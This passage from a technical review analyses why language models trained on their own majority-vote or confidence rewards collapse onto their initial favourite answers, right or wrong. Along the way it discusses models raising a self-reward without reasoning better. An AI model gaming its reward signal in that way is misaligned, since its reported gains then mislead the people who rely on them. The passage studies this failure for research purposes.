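To explain the result for rollouts, He et al. reason that a larger group picks the same answer more consistently and so strengthens it faster. A vote among 32 responses identifies the model's favourite answer more reliably than a vote among four, but on hard problems that favourite is often wrong. A small group makes more mistakes about which answer leads, and those mistakes sometimes slow the drift towards a wrong one.

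They attribute the faster collapse with small mini-batches to stale rewards. After the first update in a step, the remaining rollouts and their rewards come from an older version of the model. That may well matter, but small mini-batches also mean more updates. Twenty steps contain 1,280 updates with a mini-batch of 1, compared with 20 updates with a mini-batch of 64. The run that collapsed within 20 steps may therefore have lasted for more updates than the default run, which collapsed at step 280. The sweep doesn't separate the effect of stale rewards from the effect of more training.

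The evidence on the KL penalty is also limited. He and colleagues argue that a penalty designed for a fixed reward can't stabilize training when the reward changes with the model, but they tested only one weight above zero. That weight, 0.005, was five times the one in Shafayat and colleagues' experiments, but still weak. A much heavier penalty would presumably prevent both collapse and most of the gain by keeping the model close to its starting point.

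Finally, the researchers combined the choices that had made training more stable and trained the model for longer. It still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, roughly four passes through the problems. The researchers don't name the reward used in this run, although the experiments around it use majority voting. At 64 problems a step, the model had worked on about 64,000 problems by then, counting repeats. Shafayat and colleagues' model had seen about 19,000 by step 1,200, so step counts from the two studies are not directly comparable.

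### Whether collapse is inevitable

In the sweep, engineering choices changed the time to collapse fivefold for one model on one dataset. With majority voting, the model collapsed within 180 steps with 32 rollouts, at step 280 with the default settings, and at about step 1,000 with the most stable settings. These results don't fit the paper's abstract, which attributes the timing of collapse to the model's prior rather than to engineering choices. The prior here means how well the model's confidence matched correctness before training. It may still determine which of two models lasts longer under the same settings.

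He and colleagues state their main conclusion in two ways. The cautious version is that collapse is inevitable once confidence no longer tracks correctness. This is nearly true by definition, because they measure collapse as the self-reward ceasing to track correctness. The bolder version is that every method eventually fails, however well its settings are chosen. That would be an important result, but no finite set of runs could establish it, and some of their own runs don't support it.

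Self-certainty is the clearest exception. In the appendix results, it neither collapsed nor improved much at any number of rollouts, and accuracy on AMC stayed between about 27% and 35%. The researchers exempt it from their claim that the KL penalty fails to prevent eventual collapse. They also say it needs a separate analysis, so their general argument for why self-rewards drive a model towards certainty doesn't fully cover it.

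Other groups, however, have seen self-certainty fail. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* trained several Qwen and Llama models on 1,024 problems each, and self-certainty led to collapse in every setting. The 100-token templates in *Two is better than one* are another example. The flat curves in the appendix therefore probably reflect a short run, or a reward that had little effect on this particular model. These failures also cast doubt on the five-way comparison's ranking of self-certainty as one of the two most durable rewards, since it failed even on the mathematics-specialized models that majority voting had improved.

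The experiments were also limited in range, since the five-way comparison and the full sweep used one 1.7-billion-parameter model and one training set. He and colleagues tried majority voting on 11 models, but the largest had 8 billion parameters, and the outcome varied with the model's earlier training. They also compared four training sets for one pass each. Accuracy clearly declined on the two largest, with about 40,000 and 56,000 problems, while training on MATH and DAPO was still steady or improving. But at 64 problems a step, a pass through the largest set takes about 875 steps and a pass through MATH only 125, so the model also had more time to fail on the larger sets. Runs on 128 or fewer problems did not collapse in 600 steps, which is another exception to the bolder claim.

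The evidence for collapse is strongest for majority vote, the two entropy-based rewards and raw probability on large, varied sets of mathematics problems. None of the settings tested there gave lasting protection, and for three of these four rewards the formula shows how a model can score higher without reasoning better. These experiments did not test whether a much larger model would also collapse, but the comparisons between sizes give little reason to expect larger models to do better. Qwen3-4B-Base became unstable much earlier than the 1.7-billion-parameter version, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama variant collapsed about 40 steps before its 3-billion-parameter counterpart. He and colleagues suggest that larger models may fit the errors in a noisy reward faster. But in their separate measurement of collapse times, Qwen3-8B-Base lasted until step 383, about 100 steps longer than the 1.7-billion-parameter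 model, so size alone doesn't determine how long training stays useful.

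## Why self-reward sharpens what the model already prefers

Theory that treats each problem separately predicts that training makes a model converge on the answer it favoured at the start, right or wrong. The theory also predicts how fast this happens and what conditions would stop it.

### The model as its own verifier

Training on self-reward can improve a model, even though the data-processing inequality, a basic result of information theory, implies that reworking a model's own outputs can't add information the model didn't have. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) explains the gains as a matter of computation. A model can easily compute the probability of a given response by multiplying its token probabilities. Finding the most probable response is much harder because it requires searching an enormous set of possible texts, and in the worst case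 it is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every instance efficiently). A model can therefore prefer a response that ordinary sampling rarely produces.

Huang and colleagues use the word sharpening for any process that shifts a model towards responses with a higher self-reward. In their theorems, the self-reward of a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is its log-probability under the starting model $\pi_0$:

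$$r(y\,|\,x) = \log \pi_0(y\,|\,x)$$

Let $y^*(x)$ be the starting model's most probable response to prompt $x$. A trained model is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if it gives $y^*(x)$ a probability of at least $1-\delta$ on all but a fraction $\epsilon$ of prompts. This definition does not require $y^*(x)$ to be correct. It is a separate hypothesis that a model's most probable responses tend to be good.

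Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, doesn't reliably find $y^*$. Suppose a response can begin with A (55%) or B (45%). After A, two continuations are equally likely, so each full response has a probability of 27.5%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, which gives that full response a probability of 40.5%. Greedy decoding starts with A and misses it. But greedy decoding always finds a response that has more than half of the total probability, so it's enough to sharpen the model until $y^*$ passes that point.

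The cost of sharpening depends on coverage, meaning how often the starting model already produces its own favourite response. Huang and colleagues measure it with

$$C = \text{mean}_x \frac{1}{\pi_0(y^*(x)\,|\,x)}$$

If the favourite has a probability of 1% on every prompt, $C$ is 100, which is also the average number of samples it takes to see the favourite once. A few prompts on which the favourite is improbable can dominate the average. If the favourite has a probability of 50% on half the prompts and 0.1% on the other half, $C$ is 501. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples responses and reads their probabilities needs a number of samples proportional to $C$, apart from logarithmic factors.

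Their fine-tuning method draws many responses per prompt, keeps the most probable one and trains the model to imitate it. The number of samples it needs matches the lower bound in its dependence on $C$ and $\epsilon$, up to logarithmic factors, so no method of this type can do much better in the worst case. The reinforcement-learning method maximizes the self-reward minus a KL penalty with weight $\beta$, and its optimum is

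$$\pi(y\,|\,x) \propto \pi_0(y\,|\,x)^{1+1/\beta}$$

With $\beta = 1$, this squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Two responses at 60% and 40% become 69% and 31%, but two at 51% and 49% become only 52% and 48%. The theorems for reinforcement learning therefore require the most probable response to exceed every other in probability by some minimum ratio. Fine-tuning needs no such margin, because once both responses are in the sample, the program keeps the more probable one however small the difference.

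Reinforcement learning can do better than fine-tuning when coverage is poor. If the algorithm gets a bonus for exploring and the probabilities of different responses are related in a simple enough way, it can infer which unseen responses would score highly. The number of samples it needs then no longer depends on $C$, and for one simple class of models it needs exponentially fewer samples. Exploration helps the algorithm sharpen the model, but the algorithm still searches only for the response the starting model rates highest.

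These theorems keep the self-reward fixed at the starting model's probabilities, whereas the training runs in the earlier sections recomputed it as the model changed. With a fixed reward and a fixed $\beta$, the model sharpens only partly and then stops changing. If each new model supplies the next reward and also serves as the next reference for the penalty, the probability of the 60% response rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, and keeps rising.

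Huang and colleagues also tested whether more probable responses tend to be better. They drew up to 50 responses per prompt from several models, most of them small, and picked the most probable one without any training. This was more accurate than a single random sample for every pair of model and task, but it beat greedy decoding less consistently. Correct responses also tended to have higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones in every pair they examined. Accuracy sometimes fell as the number of samples grew, either because the model was too weak at the task for its probabilities to be useful or because the most probable responses were too short to include the necessary reasoning, a problem that also arose when raw probability was the training reward.

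Fine-tuning on the selected responses kept some of the gain. Relative to greedy decoding, the accuracy of Microsoft's Phi-3.5-Mini rose by 19% on MATH but only 2% on GSM8K. These figures come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they show what sharpening can achieve when training stops at the right point.

### How one update changes the odds

Majority voting sharpens the distribution over final answers, while rewarding log-probability sharpens the distribution over complete responses, so they can favour different answers in the same model. Suppose a model reaches the answer 12 by five different derivations, each with a probability of 10%, and the answer 15 by a single derivation with a probability of 20%. The remaining 30% is spread thinly over other answers. The most probable response ends in 15, so rewarding log-probability favours 15. The five derivations of 12 add up to 50%, so majority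 voting over many samples favours 12.

For majority voting, He and colleagues start from the usual objective of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty:

$$\text{mean}_{y\sim\pi}\, r(y) - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the model at step $k$, and $r$ is its majority-vote reward of 1 or 0. The best possible $\pi$ has a simple form. Define

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_k(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

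where $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into $\beta\log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimum therefore multiplies the probability of every response with the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales everything.

Let $p$ be the share of probability on the majority answer. Rescaling cancels in the odds $p/(1-p)$, so one fully optimized step gives

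$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Take a majority share of 0.40 and $\beta = 1$. The odds start at 0.67, and each step multiplies them by 2.72:

| Full steps | Odds | Majority share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 1.81 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 4.93 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 13.4 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 36.4 | 0.97 |

The calculation would be the same if the answer at 0.40 were wrong. The size of its lead over the next answer doesn't matter either, as long as the vote picks it. With two answers at 51% and 49%, squaring the probabilities raised the leader by only one point, but a full majority-vote step with $\beta = 1$ raises it to 74%.

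Cordero-Encinar and Duncan (2025), in *Certified Self-Consistency*, obtain the same exponential reweighting and treat it as a way to save computation. They ask how many samples it takes to be confident that the answer leading a vote really is the model's most probable answer. For a leader with share $p_1$, a runner-up with share $p_2$ and an allowed error rate $\varepsilon$, the number is roughly

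$$\frac{2(p_1+p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}\,\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

Certifying the model's most probable answer takes about 320 samples when the top two answers have shares of 0.40 and 0.30 and the allowed error rate is 10%. After one full training step with $\beta = 1$, the shares are 0.64 and 0.18, and about 17 samples are enough. But the certificate only shows which answer is most probable under the model, not whether it is correct. If that answer is wrong, training reduces the number of samples needed to certify a wrong answer.

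The update multiplies the probability of every response with the majority answer by the same factor, so their probabilities relative to one another stay the same. In the limit, the model should write the same reasoning, with the same variety, as it did before training when it reached that answer. But Shafayat and colleagues' collapsed model wrote nearly random text, so the formula describes changes in an answer's share much better than changes in the text.

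The result also depends on using $\pi_k$ as the reference for the penalty. Each step of the derivation penalizes KL divergence from the current model, which slows the movement but never pulls the model back. The training loop from the first section instead penalizes divergence from the starting model. The optimum then multiplies the initial odds by $e^{1/\beta}$ only once, however long training lasts. With $\beta = 1$, the share in the example would stop at 0.64.

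In principle, then, a KL penalty can prevent lock-in. But at the weight of 0.005 that He and colleagues tested, the factor $e^{1/\beta}$ is $e^{200}$, so the ceiling is practically 1. Keeping an answer that starts at 0.40 from rising above 0.90 would require a $\beta$ of about 0.38, 77 times the tested weight. The comparison is rough because GRPO rescales rewards, but it may explain why weak penalties delayed the collapse without preventing it.

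He et al. extend the argument to confidence rewards by writing them in terms of the cross-entropy between the model's distribution and an anchor distribution. For self-certainty, the anchor is the uniform distribution, and the reward grows as the model moves away from it. For sequence log-probability, the anchor puts all probability on the token the model sampled, and the reward grows as the model moves towards it. Both rewards are higher when the model's distribution is more concentrated, so they push training in the same direction, but they differ in strength and need not favor the same answer.

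The researchers also trained the 1.7-billion-parameter model separately on each of 25 MATH500 problems, with sequence log-probability as the reward. On 22 problems, training only made the model more certain of its initial greedy answer, right or wrong. On the other three, the answer changed between correct and incorrect. These changes are consistent with the fact that the greedy answer isn't always the response with the highest reward. On two of the three problems, the greedy answer was wrong at first, but the highest-reward rollout was usually correct, and training moved the model towards it.

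### Whether a rising share has to reach 1

From the odds update, He and colleagues derive their Theorem 1. It considers a model that repeatedly votes on one problem and takes one training step after each vote. The theorem rests on two assumptions:

- The majority answer stays the same at every step.
- The share of probability on that answer rises at every step.

The conclusion that the share converges to 1 geometrically is correct for full steps, where the remainder $1-p$ eventually shrinks by a factor of $e^{-1/\beta}$ per step. With $\beta = 1$, the remainder in the table shrinks by factors of 0.59, 0.47, 0.41 and 0.38, which approach $e^{-1}$, or 0.37.

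Real training doesn't take full steps. It makes a small move towards the optimum, collects new rollouts and votes again. The theorem's second assumption is meant to cover this, but a share that always rises need not approach 1. Consider the sequence

$$0.40,\ 0.50,\ 0.55,\ 0.575,\ \dots$$

in which each increase is half the one before. The share rises at every step and never exceeds what a full step would have reached, and the majority answer can stay the same throughout. Yet the share converges to 0.60. Both assumptions hold as the theorem states them, and the conclusion is false.

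The proof in the appendix uses a stronger assumption. Let $s_k$ be the fraction of a full step that training completes:

$$p_{k+1} = p_k + s_k\,(p^*_{k+1} - p_k)$$

where $p^*_{k+1}$ is the share after a full step. The proof requires every $s_k$ to stay above some fixed positive number. In the counterexample with $\beta = 1$, the fractions are 0.41, 0.22, 0.11 and so on towards zero, which the stronger assumption rules out. With it, the share does converge to 1, because the remainder always shrinks by at least some fixed proportion.

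Partial steps also change the rate. Close to certainty, the remainder shrinks per step by a factor of

$$1 - s\,(1-e^{-1/\beta})$$

If training completes a tenth of each full step and $\beta = 1$, this factor is 0.94, and the remainder halves about every 11 steps. The theorem's rate of $e^{-1/\beta}$ applies only when $s = 1$.

The first assumption also has a gap. A majority answer whose share keeps rising does not necessarily stay the most probable, although He et al. argue that it does. Its probability could rise from 0.40 to 0.42 while a rival's rises from 0.35 to 0.45 at the expense of the remaining answers. This can't happen in a full step, which shrinks the probabilities of all the other answers in the same proportion. For partial steps, the assumption needs a separate argument, which the symmetry proof discussed below supplies for exact gradients on a single problem.

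To check the assumptions, He and colleagues trained on four individual MATH500 problems with 1,024 rollouts per vote, enough that chance barely affected the vote. The leading answers began with 7% to 15% of the rollouts. Their shares rose at each of the first ten steps and reached 98.5% to 99.8% after 50 steps.

In a further test, the researchers generated rollouts once for 1,024 problems, then made 1,024 updates using fixed rewards from the initial majority votes. The majority-vote reward reached 1, as the formula predicts, but accuracy on all three test sets fell to zero. The formula can't explain that drop because it describes each training problem separately and has no term for the effect on other questions.

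### Two stable outcomes, neither tied to the truth

We can work out directly where gradient training leads in the simplest case, a problem with two possible answers and a vote among three samples. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) builds a theory of many problems from this case.

Let $p$ be the probability of the first answer, and let $z = \log(p/(1-p))$, the logarithm of its odds, be the quantity that training adjusts. A sample of the first answer earns a reward unless both other samples disagree with it, so its chance of a reward is $1-(1-p)^2$. For a sample of the second answer, the chance is $1-p^2$. The difference between these chances is $2p-1$. Multiplying by the sensitivity of the probabilities to $z$ gives the average change in $z$ per step, apart from the learning rate:

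$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This drift is zero at $p = 0$, $p = 1/2$ and $p = 1$. It is positive above one half, so $p$ rises towards 1, and negative below one half, so $p$ falls towards 0. If $p$ starts at exactly one half, random sampling in real training pushes it to one side, and the drift then moves it further in that direction.

Neither end depends on which answer is true. With gold labels and the first answer correct, the same calculation gives a drift of

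$$F_{\text{gold}} = p(1-p)$$

which is positive for every $p$ between 0 and 1. A correct answer at 10% would then rise, slowly at first, provided the model samples it at all. The self-reward multiplies this drift by $2p-1$, which is negative whenever the correct answer is behind. At 10%, training on votes pushes it down with 80% of the force with which gold labels would push it up.

Ding shows that subtracting the group's average reward multiplies the drift by two thirds, while GRPO's full normalization multiplies it by the square root of 2. Neither changes where the drift is zero. Larger groups change the shape of the curve, but the drift still pushes the model towards its current majority answer on every problem. Changing the estimator or adding more votes therefore can't create a preference for the truth.

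The drift also shows that the stronger assumption in the proof of Theorem 1 can fail. A change in $z$ changes $p$ by a further factor of $p(1-p)$, so the probability itself moves as

$$\frac{dp}{dt} \propto p^2(1-p)^2(2p-1)$$

Close to certainty, each update shrinks the remainder $1-p$ by an amount proportional to its square. A full step would shrink it by an amount proportional to the remainder itself, so the fraction of a full step completed, $s_k$, falls towards zero along with the remainder. The share $p$ still converges to 1, but more slowly than geometrically. With time measured in units set by the learning rate, going from 90% to 99% takes about 100 units and going from 99% to 99.9% takes about 900. Geometric convergence would take roughly the same time for both.

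In the four single-problem runs by He and colleagues, the remainder shrank faster than this plain gradient rule allows. Common optimizers such as Adam enlarge updates when gradients become small, which may explain the difference. The rate depends on the optimizer as well as on $\beta$, so it is less certain than the endpoint.

### How much exploration would be needed

If self-reward always concentrates probability, a term in the reward or loss that opposes this might keep probability spread out. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* calls any such term exploration and calculates how strong it must be. The word has almost the opposite meaning in the theorems by Huang and colleagues, where exploration helps an algorithm find the response to concentrate on.

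The simplest version has $n$ possible answers with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_n$. The reward for an answer is its own probability, as in the softer variant of majority voting. Exploration pulls every answer towards the uniform probability $1/n$ with strength $c$. The score $z_i$ that determines the probability of answer $i$ then changes as

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = p_i\Big(p_i - \sum_j p_j^2\Big) + c\Big(\frac{1}{n} - p_i\Big)$$

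The first term, from the reward, raises answers that are more popular than average, and the second, from exploration, lowers answers with probability above $1/n$. Suppose the probabilities are nearly even and one answer is ahead by a small amount $d$. The reward pushes it up by about $d/n$ and exploration pushes it down by $cd$, so the lead grows if $c$ is below $1/n$ and disappears if $c$ is above it.

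For a model that already favours one answer, let $M$ be that answer's share and let the others be equal. The two forces balance when

$$c = \frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

The right-hand side is largest at $M = 1/2$, where it equals $n/(4(n-1))$. Above that strength no balance exists, and the favourite loses its lead. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* proves that these two thresholds separate three regimes for three or more answers. With ten answers they are 0.10 and 0.28:

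| Exploration strength, ten answers | Stable outcomes | Share of the leading answer |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | One answer dominates | Above 90% |
| 0.10 to 0.28 | One answer dominates, or all are equal | 50% to 90%, or 10% |
| Above 0.28 | All answers are equal | 10% |

In the middle regime, the outcome depends on where the model starts. At a strength of 0.20, the balance equation has solutions at 24% and 76%. If one answer leads and the others are equal, the leader falls back to 10% if it starts below 24% and settles at 76% if it starts above. Collapse is therefore easier to prevent before an answer has pulled ahead. Once the leader has half the probability, only a strength above the upper threshold will remove its lead.

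The majority-vote reward needs considerably more exploration than this softer reward. For ten answers and groups of 16, its thresholds without GRPO's division by the standard deviation are 0.36 and 0.77, compared with 0.09 and 0.24 for the softer reward. The calculation covers only models with one leading answer and equally likely rivals. Still, the KL weight of 0.001 in the original majority-vote method is so far below these thresholds that it could hardly prevent collapse by spreading out the answers. Raising the sampling temperature doesn't prevent collapse in this model either, because it changes only the speed. That agrees with the sweep by He and colleagues, where a temperature of 1.2 delayed failure.

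Smoothing that is strong enough to rule out collapse has a serious cost, since its only stable outcome is a model that chooses among the $n$ answers at random. A bonus for rare answers is less destructive, because just above its threshold one answer can keep a lead without taking everything. Its threshold follows from a nearly unanimous group of $G$ rollouts, with one dissenter. The majority reward favours the other answers by 1. If the bonus is $c$ times the negative logarithm of an answer's share of the group, it favours the dissenter by

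$$c\left[\log G - \log\frac{G}{G-1}\right] = c\log(G-1)$$

If the program adds the bonus before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the bonus outweighs the reward when $c$ exceeds $1/\log(G-1)$, or 0.51 for groups of eight. This single-problem calculation predicted the threshold well in majority-vote training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH500 problems, where the measured threshold lay between 0.45 and 0.60.

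Neither method can correct a model whose most likely answer is wrong. The proof applies to any smooth update rule that treats all answers alike, meaning that swapping the names of two answers swaps their probabilities in the result. Suppose answer A starts out more likely than answer B. For B to overtake A, their probabilities would have to be equal at some moment. From then on they would stay equal, because the rule treats them the same way. The equations also determine the past from the present, so A and B would have been equal from the start, which contradicts A's initial lead. The order of the answers therefore never changes.

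Majority voting satisfies this condition with or without a bonus for rare answers, and with or without GRPO's normalization. The result therefore also supports the first assumption of Theorem 1, because it shows that with exact gradients on a single problem, the initial favourite stays the favourite. It doesn't cover random sampling or problems that share parameters. In an experiment with multiple-choice questions, the model's answers to some collapsed questions did switch to a different letter, which the researchers attribute to shared parameters. Such a switch can replace a right answer with a wrong one as easily as the reverse. To favour correct answers, training needs information that distinguishes them from popular ones, such as the results of a program that checks answers. Exploration can keep the correct answer among the samples, where a checker can still find it.

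## How a wrong majority answer becomes permanent

Experiments that track individual problems mostly support the prediction that the answer that starts out most likely ends up with all the probability. But early in training, the leading answer is sometimes overtaken, even when it is correct. Such reversals become very rare later in training.

### Twenty-five problems trained one at a time

He and colleagues ran the simplest version of this experiment on the 25 MATH500 problems mentioned in the previous section. Each problem had its own run of 100 epochs, with eight rollouts per update. Throughout each run the researchers checked whether the model's greedy answer was correct and whether the rollout with the highest reward was correct. They found four patterns:

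| Greedy answer | Highest-reward rollout | Result of training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at the start | Correct throughout | The model becomes surer of the correct answer |
| Wrong at the start | Wrong almost throughout | The model becomes surer of a wrong answer |
| Wrong at the start | Usually correct | The greedy answer changes to the correct one |
| Correct at the start | Alternates between correct and wrong | The greedy answer changes to a wrong one |

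The last two patterns cover only the three problems on which the greedy answer changed, and the model also grew more certain on those problems as training went on. The greedy answer changed in three of only 25 runs, so the true rate of change for problems like these could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 31%.

For the problem that went from correct to wrong, the highest-reward rollout kept switching between a correct and a wrong answer, so the model had no settled preference for training to amplify. A second run with different random samples might have ended with the correct answer.

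### The extinction window

In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems as a model trained on them together. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B with the majority-vote reward on AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH500. Each vote used 64 responses, as in Zuo and colleagues' main runs. Training made 30 passes over MATH500, with one vote per problem in each pass.

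Three measurements describe what happened to each problem:

- Label accuracy is the share of the model's responses to a problem that match the gold label.
- Match rate is the share of responses that match the majority answer, right or wrong.
- Flip rate is the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one step to the next. For a single problem, it is the share of the last five steps at which the majority answer changed.

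The last two need no gold labels. But in their introduction, Lin and colleagues also use "match rate" to mean the share of problems whose majority answer is correct, and calculating that share requires gold labels.

They compared each problem's label accuracy at the first three checkpoints with its accuracy at the last five. A problem counts as degraded if it started at 50% or more and fell by over 20 points, and as learned if it started below 15% and ended at 50% or more. These are the main categories, in per cent of problems:

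| Model | Test set | Degraded | Learned | Right throughout | Wrong throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | MATH500 | 53.8 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 36.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AMC | 12.0 | 1.2 | 24.1 | 55.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | MATH500 | 13.8 | 0.6 | 63.0 | 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AMC | 1.2 | 0.0 | 48.2 | 47.0 |
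| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 76.7 |

On MATH500, the Llama model went from right to wrong on 269 problems and from wrong to right on one. Qwen3-4B got four problems newly wrong and two newly right, probably because it already solved most of the set reliably. A single question is worth 3.3% on the AIME exams, so those results are weak evidence. Lin and colleagues conclude that the damage is worst when a model is good enough to get many problems right but not good enough to keep getting them right. A model has few correct answers to lose on problems far beyond its ability.

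Lin and colleagues also argue that overall accuracy hides this damage, because the Llama model's pass@1 on MATH500 rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. That is hard to reconcile with their own finding that label accuracy on the degraded problems fell by 63 points on average. Multiplying each category's share by its average change gives a fall of about 36 points over the whole set, so this fall and the eight-point rise can't both cover the same stretch of training. The reported pass@1 may come from an earlier checkpoint, before most of the damage. If so, an accuracy curve that ran to the end of training would have shown the damage. The breakdown is still useful evidence about which problems fail, but it doesn't establish that overall accuracy can look healthy during failure on this scale.

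The extinction window is the early period in which the correct answer can still win the vote. Lin and colleagues describe the correct answer then as a minority that later vanishes. On degraded problems, it starts with a larger share, since by definition at least half of the early responses were correct. At the start, the correct answer won the vote on about 58% of the Llama model's degraded and always-wrong MATH500 problems. Degraded problems make up 60% of that group, so the correct answer must have led on nearly all of them.

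Lin and colleagues divide the process into three phases. First, the correct answer competes with a plausible wrong one. Then, each time the wrong answer wins a vote, training rewards it and penalizes the correct one, so the wrong answer's share of the samples grows. Finally, the wrong answer wins every vote and the correct one almost disappears from the samples. For the Llama model on MATH500, the correct answer made up 41.1% of samples while the flip rate was high and 3.3% after the collapse. At 3.3%, a vote among 64 samples includes about two correct responses, and training makes both less likely.

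The window covered roughly the first third of training on MATH500, or about ten votes per problem, and closed sooner on the AIME exams. Lin and colleagues draw too sharp a line by putting the point of no return at a match rate of one half for the wrong answer. If a wrong answer has 51% of the probability and the correct one has 49%, the correct answer still wins about 44% of majority votes over 64 responses. Their observation that degraded problems rarely recovered is better supported than a fixed threshold.

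The flip rate peaked and collapsed before accuracy visibly dropped, so it can be used as an early sign that answers are settling. But it can't show whether they are settling on correct or wrong answers, because it falls in the same way in both cases. And a problem whose majority answer is wrong from the first vote may never flip.

Lin and colleagues tested whether continued updates cause the damage by weakening the reward on contested problems, giving frequent minority answers a small reward, and often skipping updates on problems that had been contested and then settled. The share of MATH500 problems on which the Llama model's accuracy fell markedly dropped from 60.2% to 28.0%. This measure includes milder falls than the degraded category does. The result supports the idea that training on the model's own votes makes it lose correct answers, but weaker and fewer updates may only have delayed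 the loss.

### A race between two close answers

Chance matters most when two answers start with nearly equal probabilities. In *The Race Is Decided Early!*, Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026) calculate how likely each answer is to win from such a start. They consider questions with a fixed list of single-token answers, so that the model's probabilities depend on one score per answer.

After each vote, training changes the score $z_a$ of answer $a$ by

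$$\Delta z_a = \eta\,\frac{N_a}{G}\,\big(\mathbf{1}[a=L]-f\big)$$

Here $N_a$ is the number of votes for answer $a$ among $G$ samples, $L$ is the winning answer and $f$ is its share of the votes. The bracket is $1-f$ for the winner and $-f$ for every other answer. The effective step $\eta$ combines the learning rate with a measure of how strongly the model's weights affect the gap between the two leading answers.

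In the group from the first section, 12 got five votes, 15 got two and 9 got one. The score for 12 rises by 0.23$\eta$, while the scores for 15 and 9 fall by 0.16$\eta$ and 0.08$\eta$, so the gap between 12 and 15 grows by 0.39$\eta$. If 15 happens to get the most votes in the next group, the gap shrinks again.

The leading answer gains on average, and near a tie its gain is proportional to its lead. Randomness in the votes also shifts the gap in either direction. An early shift matters more than a later one of the same size because the lead it creates has longer to grow. Once the lead is large, a few chance votes against it can no longer reverse it.

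Suppose first that each answer has its own separate score. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the initial probabilities of the leader and the runner-up. For small steps, Hwang and colleagues prove that

$$P(\text{runner-up wins}) \approx \Phi^c\!\left(\frac{\log(p_1/p_2)}{\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

where $\Phi^c(x)$ is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds $x$. The constant $\sigma$ adds up the noise of the votes, counting later votes less, and it depends on the group size and the starting probabilities. The square root appears because the race lasts for a number of steps proportional to $1/\eta$, and each step adds noise proportional to $\eta$. Independent pushes partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of their number.

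Suppose two answers share 80% of the probability, a third has the rest and each vote uses eight samples. Hwang and colleagues calculate a $\sigma$ of about 0.46 for this case, which gives the runner-up these chances:

| Leader and runner-up at the start | Runner-up wins, $\eta = 0.01$ | Runner-up wins, $\eta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 41% and 39% | 14% | 37% |
| 42% and 38% | 1.5% | 25% |
| 45% and 35% | Practically never | 4% |

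Their example is a question with ten options, two of them close leaders, with eight samples per vote and $\eta$ at 0.02. The runner-up wins in 30% of runs, as the formula predicts. With a $\sigma$ like the one above, this rate corresponds to a leader only about 3% more probable than the runner-up, such as 30.5% against 29.5%. In 90% of 4,000 simulated runs, the leading option changed for the last time long before a typical run locked in.

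The earlier proof that the initially most likely answer stays most likely assumes that every update equals its exact average. This law describes the added effect of random sampling. Sampling noise doesn't depend on which answer is correct, so a correct answer with a narrow lead can lose it to a wrong one as easily as a wrong answer can lose it to the correct one.

Noise does little to help a correct answer that starts far behind. In the limit of small steps, answers below the two leaders never win. Hwang and colleagues also ran 240,000 simulations in which two answers started at or near 20% each and six others at about 10%, and none of the six ever won. This matters because correct solutions to complex reasoning tasks are often in the minority, as Wu, Tan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Majority Voting*. If several answers are tied for the lead, any of them can win, and the winner is the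 one whose initial lead plus random noise is largest.

### How shared weights change the odds

In a real network, the same weights produce every answer's score, so an update that lowers one score can also lower another. When two answers are nearly tied for the lead, training mostly lowers the scores of the remaining answers. If one of the two leading answers depends more than the other on the weights that produce those remaining answers, its score falls too.

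Hwang and colleagues illustrate this with a three-answer example in which the top two answers again hold 80% of the probability. When those two are equally likely, separate scores would raise both equally, but the shared weights raise the second three times as much as the first. The two have equal chances of winning only if the first starts at about 41.7% and the second at about 38.3%. With separate scores and $\eta$ at 0.01, the second would win from there in only about 3% of runs.

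Lowering the learning rate reduces the noise but leaves the total effect of the shared weights about the same, so it doesn't restore the initial favourite's advantage. The outcome becomes more predictable, but the winner may still be the answer that was initially the second most likely. The proof that the order of answers never changes doesn't rule this out, because it requires an update rule that treats all answers alike, and updates to a network's shared weights generally don't.

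Training on one question also changes the model's answers to others. When Hwang and colleagues trained a model on 64 questions together, only 8% of the total push on the gap between a question's two leading answers came from that question's own votes. The answer that initially led won on 68% of the questions, compared with 83% when they trained on the same questions separately. The measured links between questions were also a good predictor of the direction in which the model's choice of letters shifted.

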